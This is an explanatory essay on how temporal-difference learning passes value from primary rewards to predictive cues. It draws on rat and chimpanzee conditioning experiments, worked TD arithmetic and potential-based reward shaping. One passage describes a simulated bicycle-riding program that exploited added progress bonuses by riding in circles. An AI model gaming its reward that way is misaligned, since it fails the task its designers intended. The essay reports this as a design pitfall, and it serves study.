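# How value passes from primary reward to its predictors in temporal-difference learning

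## Reward, value and the question

Animals that learn from reward come to value things that only predict it. A hungry rat will work for sugar, and if a light has regularly come on before the sugar, the rat will work for the light too. Researchers most often propose temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, as the mechanism. It corrects the learner's estimate of each situation's value using the reward and the estimated value of the situation that follows.

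*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical experiment of this kind. For two to three weeks, rats were given half-minute cues, including lights, some of which ended with three flavoured sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the food cup and added two levers or chains. Working one produced a cue that had previously come before sugar, while working the other produced a control cue with little or no link to food, each for one second. The rats worked more for the cue linked to sugar, though neither lever or chain ever delivered a pellet. The control was needed because rats might work a lever or chain simply to make something happen.

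On the usual account, some internal signal registers how good the present moment is, and that signal drives the rat's learning. The light matters to the rat only because it was once part of a sequence that ended in the signal. Why, then, does the rat pursue lights and sugar and not the signal itself? The same puzzle arises for people, who work for money and care about one another, and would mostly deny that they are trying to bring about an event in their own brains. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that if the signal were the goal, the best possible life would be one spent pressing a button that maximised it. But people treat behaviour that comes close to this, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a disorder, and on reflection they can resist it.

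### What a learner might be after

The word "reward" has two meanings. The *reward signal* indicates how good the present moment is for a learner and drives its learning. In a machine the signal is a number, while in an animal it is probably the combined effect of many systems that register food, pain, warmth and so on, rather than a single brain event. A *primary reward* is an event that triggers the signal without prior learning, such as sugar on the tongue. A *predictor*, or cue, is a stimulus, place, object or action that regularly comes before a primary reward, as the light does.

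The sentence "the rat wants reward" can be read in two ways. A psychologist who gives the rat sugar pellets will take "reward" to mean the sugar, while a modeller will take it to mean the reward signal, written *r* in the equations. In most experiments the sugar and the signal arrive together, so a rat pursuing either would behave the same way. The goals still differ, because only a rat that wanted the signal would be content to get it from something other than sugar.

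With the predictor, and with the learner's own perception of any of these things, that makes four candidates.

| What the learner pursues | In the rat's case | A situation that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | The brain event that sugar sets off | An electrode produces the event and no sugar arrives |
| The primary reward | Sugar on the tongue | A drug stops sugar from setting off the signal |
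| A predictor | The light | The light comes on and sugar never follows |
| The learner's percept | Seeing the light, tasting the sweetness | Stimulation of the visual system makes the rat see a light while the lamp is off |

The standard model has a separate input for reward. A program that learns a video game, for instance, receives the change in its score directly as a number, which no human player does. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) doubt that animals have any such channel apart from the ordinary senses. In their view, an animal receives percepts, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to infer their value for itself. They call this "the reward paradox". They accept that animals have dedicated machinery for hunger, fatigue and other bodily needs, so the paradox applies more strongly to rewards such as exam results than to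 sugar.

Their argument is about how value reaches the animal, and it leaves open what the animal is after. If they are right, a rat meets sugar only as a taste, but the taste may or may not be all it is after. Similarly, a driver sees the road only through a windscreen but is still trying to get to a town.

### Policy, reward function and value

The lever experiment involves two kinds of learning. In the first weeks, the sugar follows the light whatever the rat does. Learning that the light predicts sugar is *Pavlovian*, named after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at the sound of a metronome that regularly preceded food. At the lever, the outcome depends on what the rat does, and learning from the consequences of its actions is *instrumental*.

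A learner's *policy* is what it does in each state, or the probability that it takes each action there. A state is a situation as the learner registers it. The *reward function* is the rule that fixes how much reward signal each event produces. Engineers write this rule for a machine. In an animal, it is presumably a product of evolution, at least at first. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, calls outcomes that are attractive because of evolution "innate incentives" and asks whether learning can add "acquired" ones. He uses "reward function" in a slightly different sense, for the numbers that a decision-maker attaches to outcomes while choosing, such as zero for the fridge and ten for the chocolate bar inside it. The difference matters because a learner can attach a number to an outcome and be wrong about the signal that the outcome will produce.

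*Value* looks further ahead than reward. The value of a state is the learner's estimate of the total reward to be expected from there on, with later reward counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward signal on the next step, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a light reliably comes on three steps before a pellet worth 1. The light itself brings a reward of 0, but its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81. The *value function* is the full set of these values, one for each state.

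Value also depends on the policy. A kitchen with chocolate in the fridge has little value for someone who never opens the fridge. The learner receives reward directly but has to estimate values from experience, and temporal-difference learning is one way to do this.

### Outcome devaluation

A learner can use its expectations of reward in two ways. It can act on a *cached value*, a single number stored with a state or action that summarizes the reward that has tended to follow. This doesn't require consulting any memory of which outcome the value came from. Alternatively, it can use *planning*, which means working out what each action would lead to and how good that outcome would be. A planner needs a memory of the outcomes themselves, and it can change its choice as soon as it values an outcome differently. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*,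 locate cached value in the cue itself and say that a planner infers the cue's value from a later event, such as the food.

During training both kinds of learner press the lever, so watching them press settles nothing. Psychologists separate them with a procedure called outcome devaluation.

1. **Training.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenters spoil the food for the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill afterwards. Burke and colleagues gave their rats ten minutes with the pellets in the home cage and then at once injected lithium chloride, which causes sickness. A comparison group had the same injections but ate the pellets on alternate days, and so had no reason to connect the two. The treatment went on until the first group refused the pellets, which took two or three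 sessions.
3. **Test.** The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. The experimenters count presses and compare the two groups.

A planner should press less from the start. It remembers that the lever leads to pellets and now finds pellets disgusting, and it can combine the two even though it has never pressed the lever and then felt sick. A learner with only a cached value should press as before, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value. The lever has to be out of reach during the second step because a rat that pressed, ate and fell ill could lower the cached value directly.

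The test runs without food for a similar reason. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that withholding the outcome prevents new learning about its value during the test. If each press still delivered a pellet that the rat now disliked, the caching learner would correct its stored value within a few trials. Both kinds of learner would then stop pressing, and the experiment would no longer distinguish them. Withholding food also makes all the rats slow down as pressing goes unrewarded, but this affects both groups, and the evidence is the difference between them, especially in the first minutes.

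In an experiment by Balleine that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press for food, and one group was then fed until full. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing did bring food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Rigoli's explanation is that they had only ever eaten this food while hungry and had to taste it when full to learn that it was no longer worth having. A full rat that keeps pressing in the test without food may therefore be acting on a cached value, or it may be planning with an outdated estimate of the food's value. Researchers need to check that the rat refuses the food, as Burke and colleagues did, before they can conclude that the value was cached.

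Rats show both patterns. Daw and colleagues report that rats press a lever less for spoiled food after moderate training, but keep pressing about as much as before if they have had long training with one lever and one food.

As Rigoli points out, the rat that works for a light needs the same test. It may work for the light only because it expects sugar to follow. If so, spoiling the sugar before the lever appears should make the rat less willing to press it, but in the experiments of Burke and colleagues it did not. So the predictor itself is a serious candidate for what the animal pursues.

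Devaluation is much less useful for distinguishing the first two candidates. Sickness changes the rat's response to sugar and presumably also the signal that sugar sets off. The rat would therefore stop pressing whether it planned to get sugar because it liked sugar, or planned to get the signal and saw sugar as a way of producing it. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter has to break the link between sugar and signal, which devaluation leaves intact.

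### Shaping, predicting and aiming

Much of the disagreement about what learners want comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that reward shapes the learner, that the learner predicts reward, and that the learner aims at reward.

Reward shapes a learner by causing a change in it that makes it act differently next time. This is true of anything that learns from reward, more or less by definition, but we can't infer from it what the learner represents or wants. Turner (2022) applies this point to artificial learners in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He suggests that rewarding a neural network for picking up trash strengthens whatever inside it recognises trash, seeks it out and puts it away. In his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the resulting network need not care about the reward signal.

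A learner takes the further step of predicting reward if some quantity inside it tracks the reward to come, as a value function does. Some reward learners have no such quantity, because they adjust the policy directly without estimating future reward. A system can also predict something without wanting it, as a barometer does with rain.

Whether a learner *aims* at reward depends on what it would do if reward were separated from its usual causes. The barometer comparison starts to fail here, because a value function guides action as well as predicting reward. A learner that always picks the action with the highest expected reward is plainly aiming at reward if it is a planner that represents the reward signal as one outcome among others and ranks its options by it. The caching learner is harder to classify. Its value for the light is an estimate of future reward, given how it was learned.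 Yet if sugar stops following the light, the learner keeps heading for the light until further experience lowers the estimate. This could be described as aiming at reward with outdated information or as aiming at the light, and the behaviour up to that point fits both descriptions.

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. That seems the right question, because the answer may well differ between a planner and a caching learner.

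De Font-Reaulx traces the problem to people expecting reward to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that update the learner, and also to be what the learner is trying to achieve. He proposes to separate these two roles, using vision as his model. Light on the retina updates the brain's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object's distance, not about the retina. Similarly, he argues, a reward signal is evidence about a quantity he calls "basic value", which is what the learner is trying to achieve. The comparison shows that a signal can train a representation without being what the representation is about. It is weaker as an argument that reward works this way, because in vision there is a real object at some distance, and it is much less clear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx replies that his account doesn't need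 anything in the world to correspond to basic value. Someone could organise their life around holiness, and that pursuit would explain what they did even if nothing were holy.

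## How temporal-difference learning passes value back to predictors

A learner has to acquire its values from experience, whatever they are about. Learning the value of a cue such as the light is hard because the sugar comes later, sometimes after several other events. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles this delay by adjusting the value of each state towards the value of the state that follows it. It grew out of an older rule for Pavlovian learning that doesn't use the value of the next state.

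### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn about a cue only when events surprise them. In their model every cue has an "associative strength", a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome. If a tone and a light come on together before a reward, the light's strength changes on each trial by

change in V(light) = α × [R − (V(tone) + V(light))]

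and the tone's strength changes in the same way. R is the size of the reward, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the animal got minus what all the cues together led it to expect.

Rescorla and Wagner mainly wanted to explain blocking, which Leon Kamin had discovered in rats. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version with rabbits, in which the outcome is unpleasant but the rule works the same way. The rabbit first learns to close its inner eyelid when it hears a tone that comes before a puff of air. The experimenters then present the tone and a light together, still followed by the puff. When they later present the light alone, the rabbit barely responds. A rabbit that was never trained on the tone alone learns to respond to the light without difficulty.

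By the end of the first stage, V(tone) has reached R, so the bracket contains R − (R + 0) = 0 and the light gains no value. When an outcome is already fully predicted, there is no error to give a new cue value. The same would presumably apply to the reward signal itself, if a learner could perceive it as another event accompanying sugar it already expected.

Blocking also shows a limit of the rule. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that animals do learn about the added cue if the experimenters change the amount of the reward, and that changing only its sensory properties can have the same effect. A larger reward leaves an error, so the rule explains that case. But if the new food tastes different and is exactly as good as the old one, the value error is still zero, so neither the rule nor basic TD learning explains why the animals learn.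 They presumably also learn from errors in predicting which outcome they will get, not only how much it will be worth.

The failures that led to TD learning have to do with time. In one of Pavlov's experiments, his assistant took a dog that already salivated at a metronome and repeatedly showed it a black square just before the metronome sounded. After ten of these trials the dog salivated at the square, though food had never followed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, says the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain it because the rule has no mechanism for passing strength from one stimulus to an earlier one. The rule in fact predicts the opposite effect. With no food, R is 0, and if the metronome's strength is 1, the error is −1, so the square should become a signal that food is not coming.

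The rule also treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot represent how long a cue lasts or how long the reward takes to arrive. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* rejects the fix of cutting the trial into short steps and applying the rule to each, because animals' responses also anticipate events beyond the next step. With that fix, the rule would update the strength of a light two steps before the sugar using only the next step, which contains no sugar, so the light's strength would stay at zero however many trials the rat had.

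### The TD error

Sutton and Barto introduced TD learning in the 1980s. It keeps the idea of learning from surprise but changes what counts as the result of a step. The learner compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the value of the state it has just reached:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state the learner is leaving, and s′ (read "s prime") is the state it enters.
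- r is the reward signal on that step. It is often zero.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's current estimates of the two states' values.
- γ is the discount already introduced.
- δ (delta) is the TD error. It is positive if things have turned out better than V(s) implied and negative if they have turned out worse.
- α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error by which the learner corrects its estimate.
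- The arrow means that the new number on the right replaces the old one on the left.

The rule follows from the definition of value, by which the total reward expected from a state is the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the total expected from the next state. If the estimates are right, r + γV(s′) equals V(s) on average. When the two differ, the learner treats r + γV(s′) as the better estimate, because it includes one step of real experience, and moves V(s) part of the way towards it.

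A temporal-difference (TD) learner corrects one estimate using another, which engineers call bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the driver is sitting in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25, for a total of 50. A TD learner can move the first estimate from 30 towards 50 while still in the jam, whereas someone who learned only from final results would have to get home before correcting it.

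The fixed discount γ is a simplification that takes the same percentage off for every step of delay, so a learner's preference between two future rewards should never reverse merely because both have come closer. But people and animals often switch to the smaller reward once it is near. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, reproduced the animal pattern by combining many small TD learners, each with its own γ. The mismatch therefore probably comes from using a single γ, not from the error rule.

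### A chain of two cues

Suppose a light, A, always leads to a tone, B, and B always leads to food. The food brings a reward signal of 1 as the animal leaves B, and the trial then ends, so there is no later value to add. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all values start at zero.

On the first trial, leaving A brings no reward and leads to B, which has no value yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The error on leaving B is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(B) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, B has value when A leads to it, so the error on leaving A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(A) rises to 0.225.

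| Trial | Error on leaving A | V(A) afterwards | Error on leaving B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

V(A) is a cached value because A gains all of it from B's value and none directly from the food. A would have gained just as much if B's value had come from water or warmth.

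In this simple form, value moves back one state per trial, so a cue twenty steps before food would gain no value until about the twentieth trial. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) simulated a cue that came on twenty steps before a possible reward. The error from each trial moved back towards the cue one step at a time over later trials.

The same arithmetic gives Pavlov's result. Let B be the metronome, with a value of 1 from earlier training, and let A be the black square, with a value of 0. On the first trial, the step from A to B produces an error of 0.9, and V(A) rises to 0.45. Because no food follows the metronome, V(B) falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the first three trials. V(A) stays at 0.45 on the second trial and drops to about 0.34 on the third. Sutton and Barto find the same rise and fall in their simulations and report it in animals too.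 This makes second-order conditioning hard to demonstrate unless experimenters mix in trials on which food still follows the metronome.

A learner that waited for final results could not do this, because every trial with the square ended without food. Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, explain the difference using paths that cross. Suppose an animal reaches B by a new route, through C, on a day when the food happens to fail. A learner that used only that day's result would give C a value of zero, but a TD learner gives it 0.45 at once, because V(B) summarizes every earlier visit to B. TD makes better use of experience, but it also spreads mistakes. Greydanus and Olah point out that when a learner wrongly treats different states as alike, TD updates can make the resulting errors much worse.

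### Where the surprise ends up

At the start of training, the only error in the chain occurs when the food arrives. By the end, there is no error on leaving A, where 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, or on leaving B, where 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The animal still gets the full reward signal from the food, but learns nothing more from it because the error is zero.

One error remains, at the moment when A comes on. If W is the wait between trials, the step from W to A brings an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − V(W), which is 0.81 if W has no value. V(W) can't rise enough to cancel this error, because A arrives at unpredictable moments. V(W) rises each time A arrives and falls on each step when nothing happens. If there is a 1 in 100 chance on each step that A comes on, V(W) settles at about 0.07. If a buzzer always sounded shortly before A, the error would move to the buzzer. In general, the error ends up at the earliest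 cue that nothing else predicts. Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar shift from reward to cue, which is largely why neuroscientists took up the theory.

If the food fails to arrive after training, the error on leaving B is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and it occurs when the food was due. If food follows B only half the time, the errors never disappear. V(B) stays near 0.5, so each trial ends with an error of about +0.5 if food arrives or −0.5 if it doesn't, and these errors cancel out only on average.

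A TD learner can also time its response within a trial, as the rabbit does when it closes its eyelid most fully just as the puff arrives, but it needs some internal record of how long it has been waiting. Sutton and Barto show simulations in which the outcome comes 25 steps after the start of a cue. If each moment since the cue began counts as a separate state, the prediction climbs steadily and peaks when the outcome is due. If the learner registers only that the cue is present, the prediction is nearly flat and can't be used to time a response. Sutton and Barto regard both versions as unrealistic accounts of what an animal's brain does.

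TD learning also correctly predicted a surprising result that nobody had observed when Sutton and Barto published the model. Suppose a rabbit has learned that a tone predicts the puff, and the experimenters add a light that starts before the tone and continues alongside it. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that the tone will block the light. A TD learner also adds up the values of the cues present, but it compares successive moments. When the tone joins the light, expected value rises from 0 to 1, and the light gains value from that rise. The two cues together then predict too high a value, so the puff produces a negative error and the tone loses value. With the numbers used above, the light ends at 0.9 and the tone at 0.1. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed the prediction experimentally in 1987 and noted that other models had considerable difficulty with their data. This is better evidence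 for TD learning than blocking or second-order conditioning, which its designers already knew about.

### When the food stops or goes bad

If the food stops after the chain has been trained, with V(A) at 0.9 and V(B) at 1, the response is lost. Psychologists call this loss extinction.

| Trials without food | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
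| 4 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

When the food stops, B loses value before A does. On the first trial without food, the animal moves from A to B, a tone it still values fully, so there is no error at A. The negative error occurs when the animal leaves B, and it affects A only on the next trial. From the first trial without food onwards, A is worth more than B, even though A's value came entirely from B. The animal will therefore still approach A when it has little interest in what follows.

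The second case is outcome devaluation, in which the animal comes to dislike the food without encountering A or B. The TD rule updates a state's value only when the learner leaves that state, so V(A) stays at 0.9 and V(B) stays at 1 despite the devaluation.

The values change once the animal goes through the chain again. If the spoiled food now brings a reward signal of −1, the first pass gives an error of −1 − 1 = −2 on leaving B, and V(B) falls to 0. V(A) is still 0.9 after that pass, 0.45 after the next and 0 after the third. The animal may refuse the food from the first pass on and still respond to the light that announces it.

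Sutton and Barto describe the same lag in a maze. A rat has learned to turn left and then right to reach a box with a reward of 4. The best box on the other side has a reward of 3. The experimenters then reduce the first box's reward to 1 and put the rat directly into that box. A rat that relies on cached values will still turn left at the entrance on its next run.

Cached value therefore outlasts a change in the reward, but only until new experience corrects it. How long that takes depends on the learning rate and the length of the chain. At an α of 0.5, V(B) halves with each unrewarded trial, whereas at 0.05 it takes about fourteen trials to halve. The learner tends to correct an inflated value because it keeps returning to the cue and getting less reward than it predicted. A cue with too little value can stay undervalued much longer because the learner has no reason to go near it. So plain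 TD learning can explain why someone keeps valuing a thing for a while after it stops being rewarding, but not a motive that lasts for years in a person who constantly experiences that the old reward no longer comes.

### Eligibility traces

Moving value back one step per trial is slow. Eligibility traces speed it up by letting one error correct several earlier states at once. Each state has a trace, e(s), which goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and then fades. On every step the learner multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the state it is leaving, and applies the error to every state in proportion to its trace:

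V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the traces fade. At λ = 0, only the state just left has a trace, and the rule is the simple one used so far. At λ = 0.5, A still has a trace of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when the food arrives on the first trial. The error of 1 then raises V(A) by 0.5 × 1 × 0.45, to 0.225, one trial earlier than with λ = 0. At λ = 1, V(A) reaches 0.45 on the first trial.

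Traces also change how much the learner relies on the value of the next cue. Suppose the black square is on its first trial with the metronome and no food. With λ at 1, the step to the metronome raises V(square) to 0.45 as before. The missing food then produces an error of −1 while the square's trace is still 0.9, so V(square) drops by 0.45 to zero. A learner with such long traces depends only on the final outcome and shows no second-order conditioning on that trial. With λ at 0.5, V(square) ends at 0.225. Pavlov's dog came to salivate at the square, which suggests that animals rely at least partly on the value of the next cue and not only on the final outcome.

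The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a similar pair of mechanisms in 1943. As Sutton and Barto recount, he thought that actions leave internal traces that fade to nothing within 30 to 40 seconds. Animals can learn across longer delays, which Hull explained by proposing that cues along the way become rewarding themselves and pass reinforcement back from the goal. In experiments, delay harms learning less when regular stimuli fill the gap, as one would expect if those stimuli pass value back.

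### The actor and the critic

The TD error can also train a learner to choose actions. In an actor-critic design, the critic estimates the values of states with the TD rule, and the actor holds the policy, which chooses actions. After each step, the critic uses its error to correct its value estimate for the state just left. The actor uses the same error to make the action just taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative.

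A rat is in a chamber with a lever that turns on a light. Earlier training has given the light a value of 1, and the chamber starts at 0. When the rat presses the lever and the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. No food has arrived, so r is 0, but the actor still becomes more likely to press again. In this design, arriving at a valued state reinforces the action that led there, just as food would. The actor has no direct access to the reward signal, as Sutton and Barto point out. It receives reward only as part of an error, mixed with changes in value.

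The actor favours actions that produce positive errors, while the critic revises its estimates until the errors disappear. At the lever, the chamber gains value from the light, and the light loses value because no food follows. Both changes reduce the error. If α is 0.5 and each press counts as a separate trial, only the first press produces a positive error. If α is 0.05, the first nineteen do. After that, the errors turn negative and the actor becomes less likely to press. The theory thus predicts that animals will work for a cue that no longer leads to food, but will eventually stop.

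### Guidance without a new goal

If arriving at a valued cue works like a reward, we might expect the learner to collect cues and neglect the food. Engineers have had this problem with rewards they added by hand. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles, because it earned a bonus whenever it rode towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

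Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ (phi), its "potential", and pays a bonus on each step equal to

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With such a bonus, a policy that was best before is still best. To see why, add up the bonuses along any path that starts in state s₀, discounting later ones as usual:

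[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) term in the first bracket cancels with its match in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) term in the second cancels with its match in the third, and so on. If the potential is zero where the path ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner is already in s₀, so nothing it does can change this amount. Every policy's total shifts equally, so their ranking stays the same. A cyclist who circles back to the start loses on the way back whatever bonus the outward stretch earned. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every task.

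The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), has exactly this form, with r as the reward and the learner's own values as the potential that determines the bonus. For the rat at the lever, the light coming on is worth 0.9, and the light going out without food one step later is worth −1. Discounted to the moment of the press, that loss is −0.9, so repeatedly turning on the light yields no net reward. If the light instead gave a fixed reward of 0.9 each time, with no loss when it went out, the best policy would be to keep pressing the lever forever.

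Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but uses the potentials as its initial values. The bonus therefore looks more like an initial guess about where reward is, which experience can overturn, than another thing worth having.

The theorem applies to which policy is best under a fixed potential. It doesn't guarantee that a learner will behave well while its values are out of date. An actor with short traces credits the press with the 0.9 and hardly connects it with the −1 that follows, so the rat keeps pressing for a light that brings it nothing until the critic has lowered the light's value. The best policy under the rat's reward function stays the same throughout.

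## Conditioned reinforcers: cues that animals and people work for

Psychologists knew that animals would work for a cue long before anyone wrote down the TD rule. A *conditioned reinforcer*, or secondary reinforcer, is a once neutral stimulus that strengthens the actions that produce it because it has regularly come with reward. B. F. Skinner described an early case in the 1930s. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, a click that had been paired with food reinforced lever pressing even when no food arrived. Dog trainers who use a clicker rely on the same effect.

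A cue can also change what an animal does without the animal working for it. An "open" sign in a shop window makes people try the door, but they don't try the door in order to see the sign. Psychologists call this kind of cue a *discriminative stimulus*. It is present before the action and signals when the action is rewarded, whereas a conditioned reinforcer follows the action and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. The same light can be both a discriminative stimulus and a conditioned reinforcer.

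A cue can even boost an action that was never trained with it. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, call this conditioned motivation and describe an experiment by Corbit and Balleine. Rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose, and learned separately that one sound came before pellets and another before sucrose. When the sucrose sound played, the rats pressed the sucrose lever much more and the pellet lever a little more. No press had ever turned the sound on, so the rats weren't working for it.

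### The new-response test

To show that an animal works for a cue, experimenters have to rule out these other effects. They usually do this by making the action new. Burke and colleagues, for example, introduced the two levers or chains only after the rats had learned what the cues predicted, so the rats had no old habit of pressing for food. The cue might still excite a rat and make it press more, but excitement should raise pressing on both levers, so experimenters look at the difference between them.

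Rats pass this test reliably. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports a version with more than 1,500 rats. When a rat poked its nose into one of two holes, a lever that had previously preceded food appeared briefly. The rats strongly preferred that hole, though the preference was much stronger in some than in others.

TD learning also predicts that the effort will fade, because the cue loses value each time no food follows it. The evidence in *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues* is mixed. Rats again poked for a lever, which had come before alcohol for one group but not for the other. Poking fell over four tests without alcohol, but it fell in both groups, so part of the drop was probably the novelty of the holes wearing off. The rats trained with alcohol also had no clear preference for the productive hole at first. They developed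 one only over repeated tests, when the lever should already have been losing value. A slow TD learner could show this pattern, because the actor needs time to learn which hole works, but the result does little to distinguish TD learning from other explanations.

Fernando and colleagues add that extinction doesn't erase what the animal first learned. The animal forms a second memory, that food does not follow the cue in this place, and this memory suppresses the first. The simple TD rule instead lowers the cue's value without keeping a record of the earlier value.

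### Chimpanzees and poker chips

The most famous conditioned reinforcers are the poker chips that John Wolfe gave to six young chimpanzees at Yale in the 1930s. He taught them to put a chip into a vending machine, which delivered one grape. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account in Natural History, reports that Wolfe then threw white chips and brass slugs on the floor together. The slugs fitted the slot but delivered no grape, and within a few days the chimpanzees could tell them from the chips.

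Wolfe then made the animals earn their chips by lifting a weighted handle. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and one male, Moos, earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. Moos and a female, Bimba, would work for chips they couldn't spend until the next day, but another chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to wait an hour. *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* (Thrailkill, 2013) reports that Cowles extended the work in 1937, showing that chimpanzees could learn to save tokens before exchanging them and to distinguish tokens that bought food from those that did not.

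The weakness of these experiments is that the chips could still be exchanged for grapes, so a chimpanzee that cared only about grapes would have done everything that Moos did. Some details even favour this explanation. When Wolfe gave Moos thirty chips before he started, Moos lifted the handle only thirteen times, whereas with no chips he almost always lifted it at least a hundred times. If every chip had the same stored value, Moos should have worked as hard for the thirty-first as for the first.

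Wolfe later introduced chips that could be exchanged for different things, and thirsty animals chose red chips, which could be exchanged for water, over grape chips. A female called Bula was exchanging chips for grapes when he put a white rat on the floor beside her. She grabbed a yellow chip, which could be exchanged for a ride back to her home cage, and ran to the door. A caching learner could make the thirsty animals' choice if it kept separate values for hunger and thirst. Bula's choice looks more like planning, since she presumably had little chance to learn the value of a yellow chip when a rat was present.

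Some writers thought the chips were symbols and the chimpanzees were showing higher mental powers. In *Cumulative Record*, Skinner recalls training a rat to behave similarly. Malagodi later had rats press a lever for marbles that they could exchange for food. Thrailkill notes that when a fixed number of presses earned a marble, the rats pressed fast and steadily with occasional pauses, much like rats working directly for food. So tokens can sustain work much as food does, even in animals less clever than apes. It remains unclear whether the animals value the tokens themselves or only the food they can exchange them for.

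### Spoiling the food

To find out, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) combined the new-response test with outcome devaluation, in an experiment that Rigoli describes. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water with lithium chloride, and afterwards gave the rats their first access to a lever that turned on the cue. The rats still pressed it, as Burke and colleagues' rats later did for the cue to devalued pellets.

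Parkinson's rats learned to press after the sugar had been devalued, so the cue itself must have reinforced the pressing. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary devaluation experiment provides, because there a rat that keeps pressing may simply be repeating an action it learned when the food was still good. TD learning predicts that the cue would still reinforce pressing, since devaluing the sugar away from the cue leaves the cue's cached value intact. Rigoli goes further and concludes that the cue had entered the rats' reward function.

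Lithium chloride spoils one particular food, but a cue might lead a rat to expect something good without specifying what. In 2008, Burke and colleagues separated this general expectation from the expectation of a particular food. Rats first learned that one cue came before pellets of one flavour. The experimenters then added a second cue and switched to another flavour that the rats liked about equally. The first cue already predicted an equally good reward, so it should have blocked the second from gaining general value, but the rats could still learn that the second cue went with the new flavour.

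They worked for the second cue, which suggests that expecting a particular food is enough to make a cue reinforcing. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes, did not work for that cue but did work for one trained in the ordinary way, so general value seems to be enough too. Corbit and Balleine found a similar split when they damaged the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that links cues with outcomes. Damage to one part removed the extra pressing on the lever that earned the food the sound predicted, while damage to another part removed the general increase in pressing. A basic TD learner has only general value, stored as a single number, so it can explain at most one of these two ways a cue can be reinforcing.

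Experiments on second-order conditioning complicate matters further. Rescorla, and Holland and Rescorla in 1975, trained animals with two cues and food, then made the food unappealing. In one of these studies, as Rigoli recounts, the researchers first presented a light before food, and later played a tone before the light, without food. After the food lost its appeal, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

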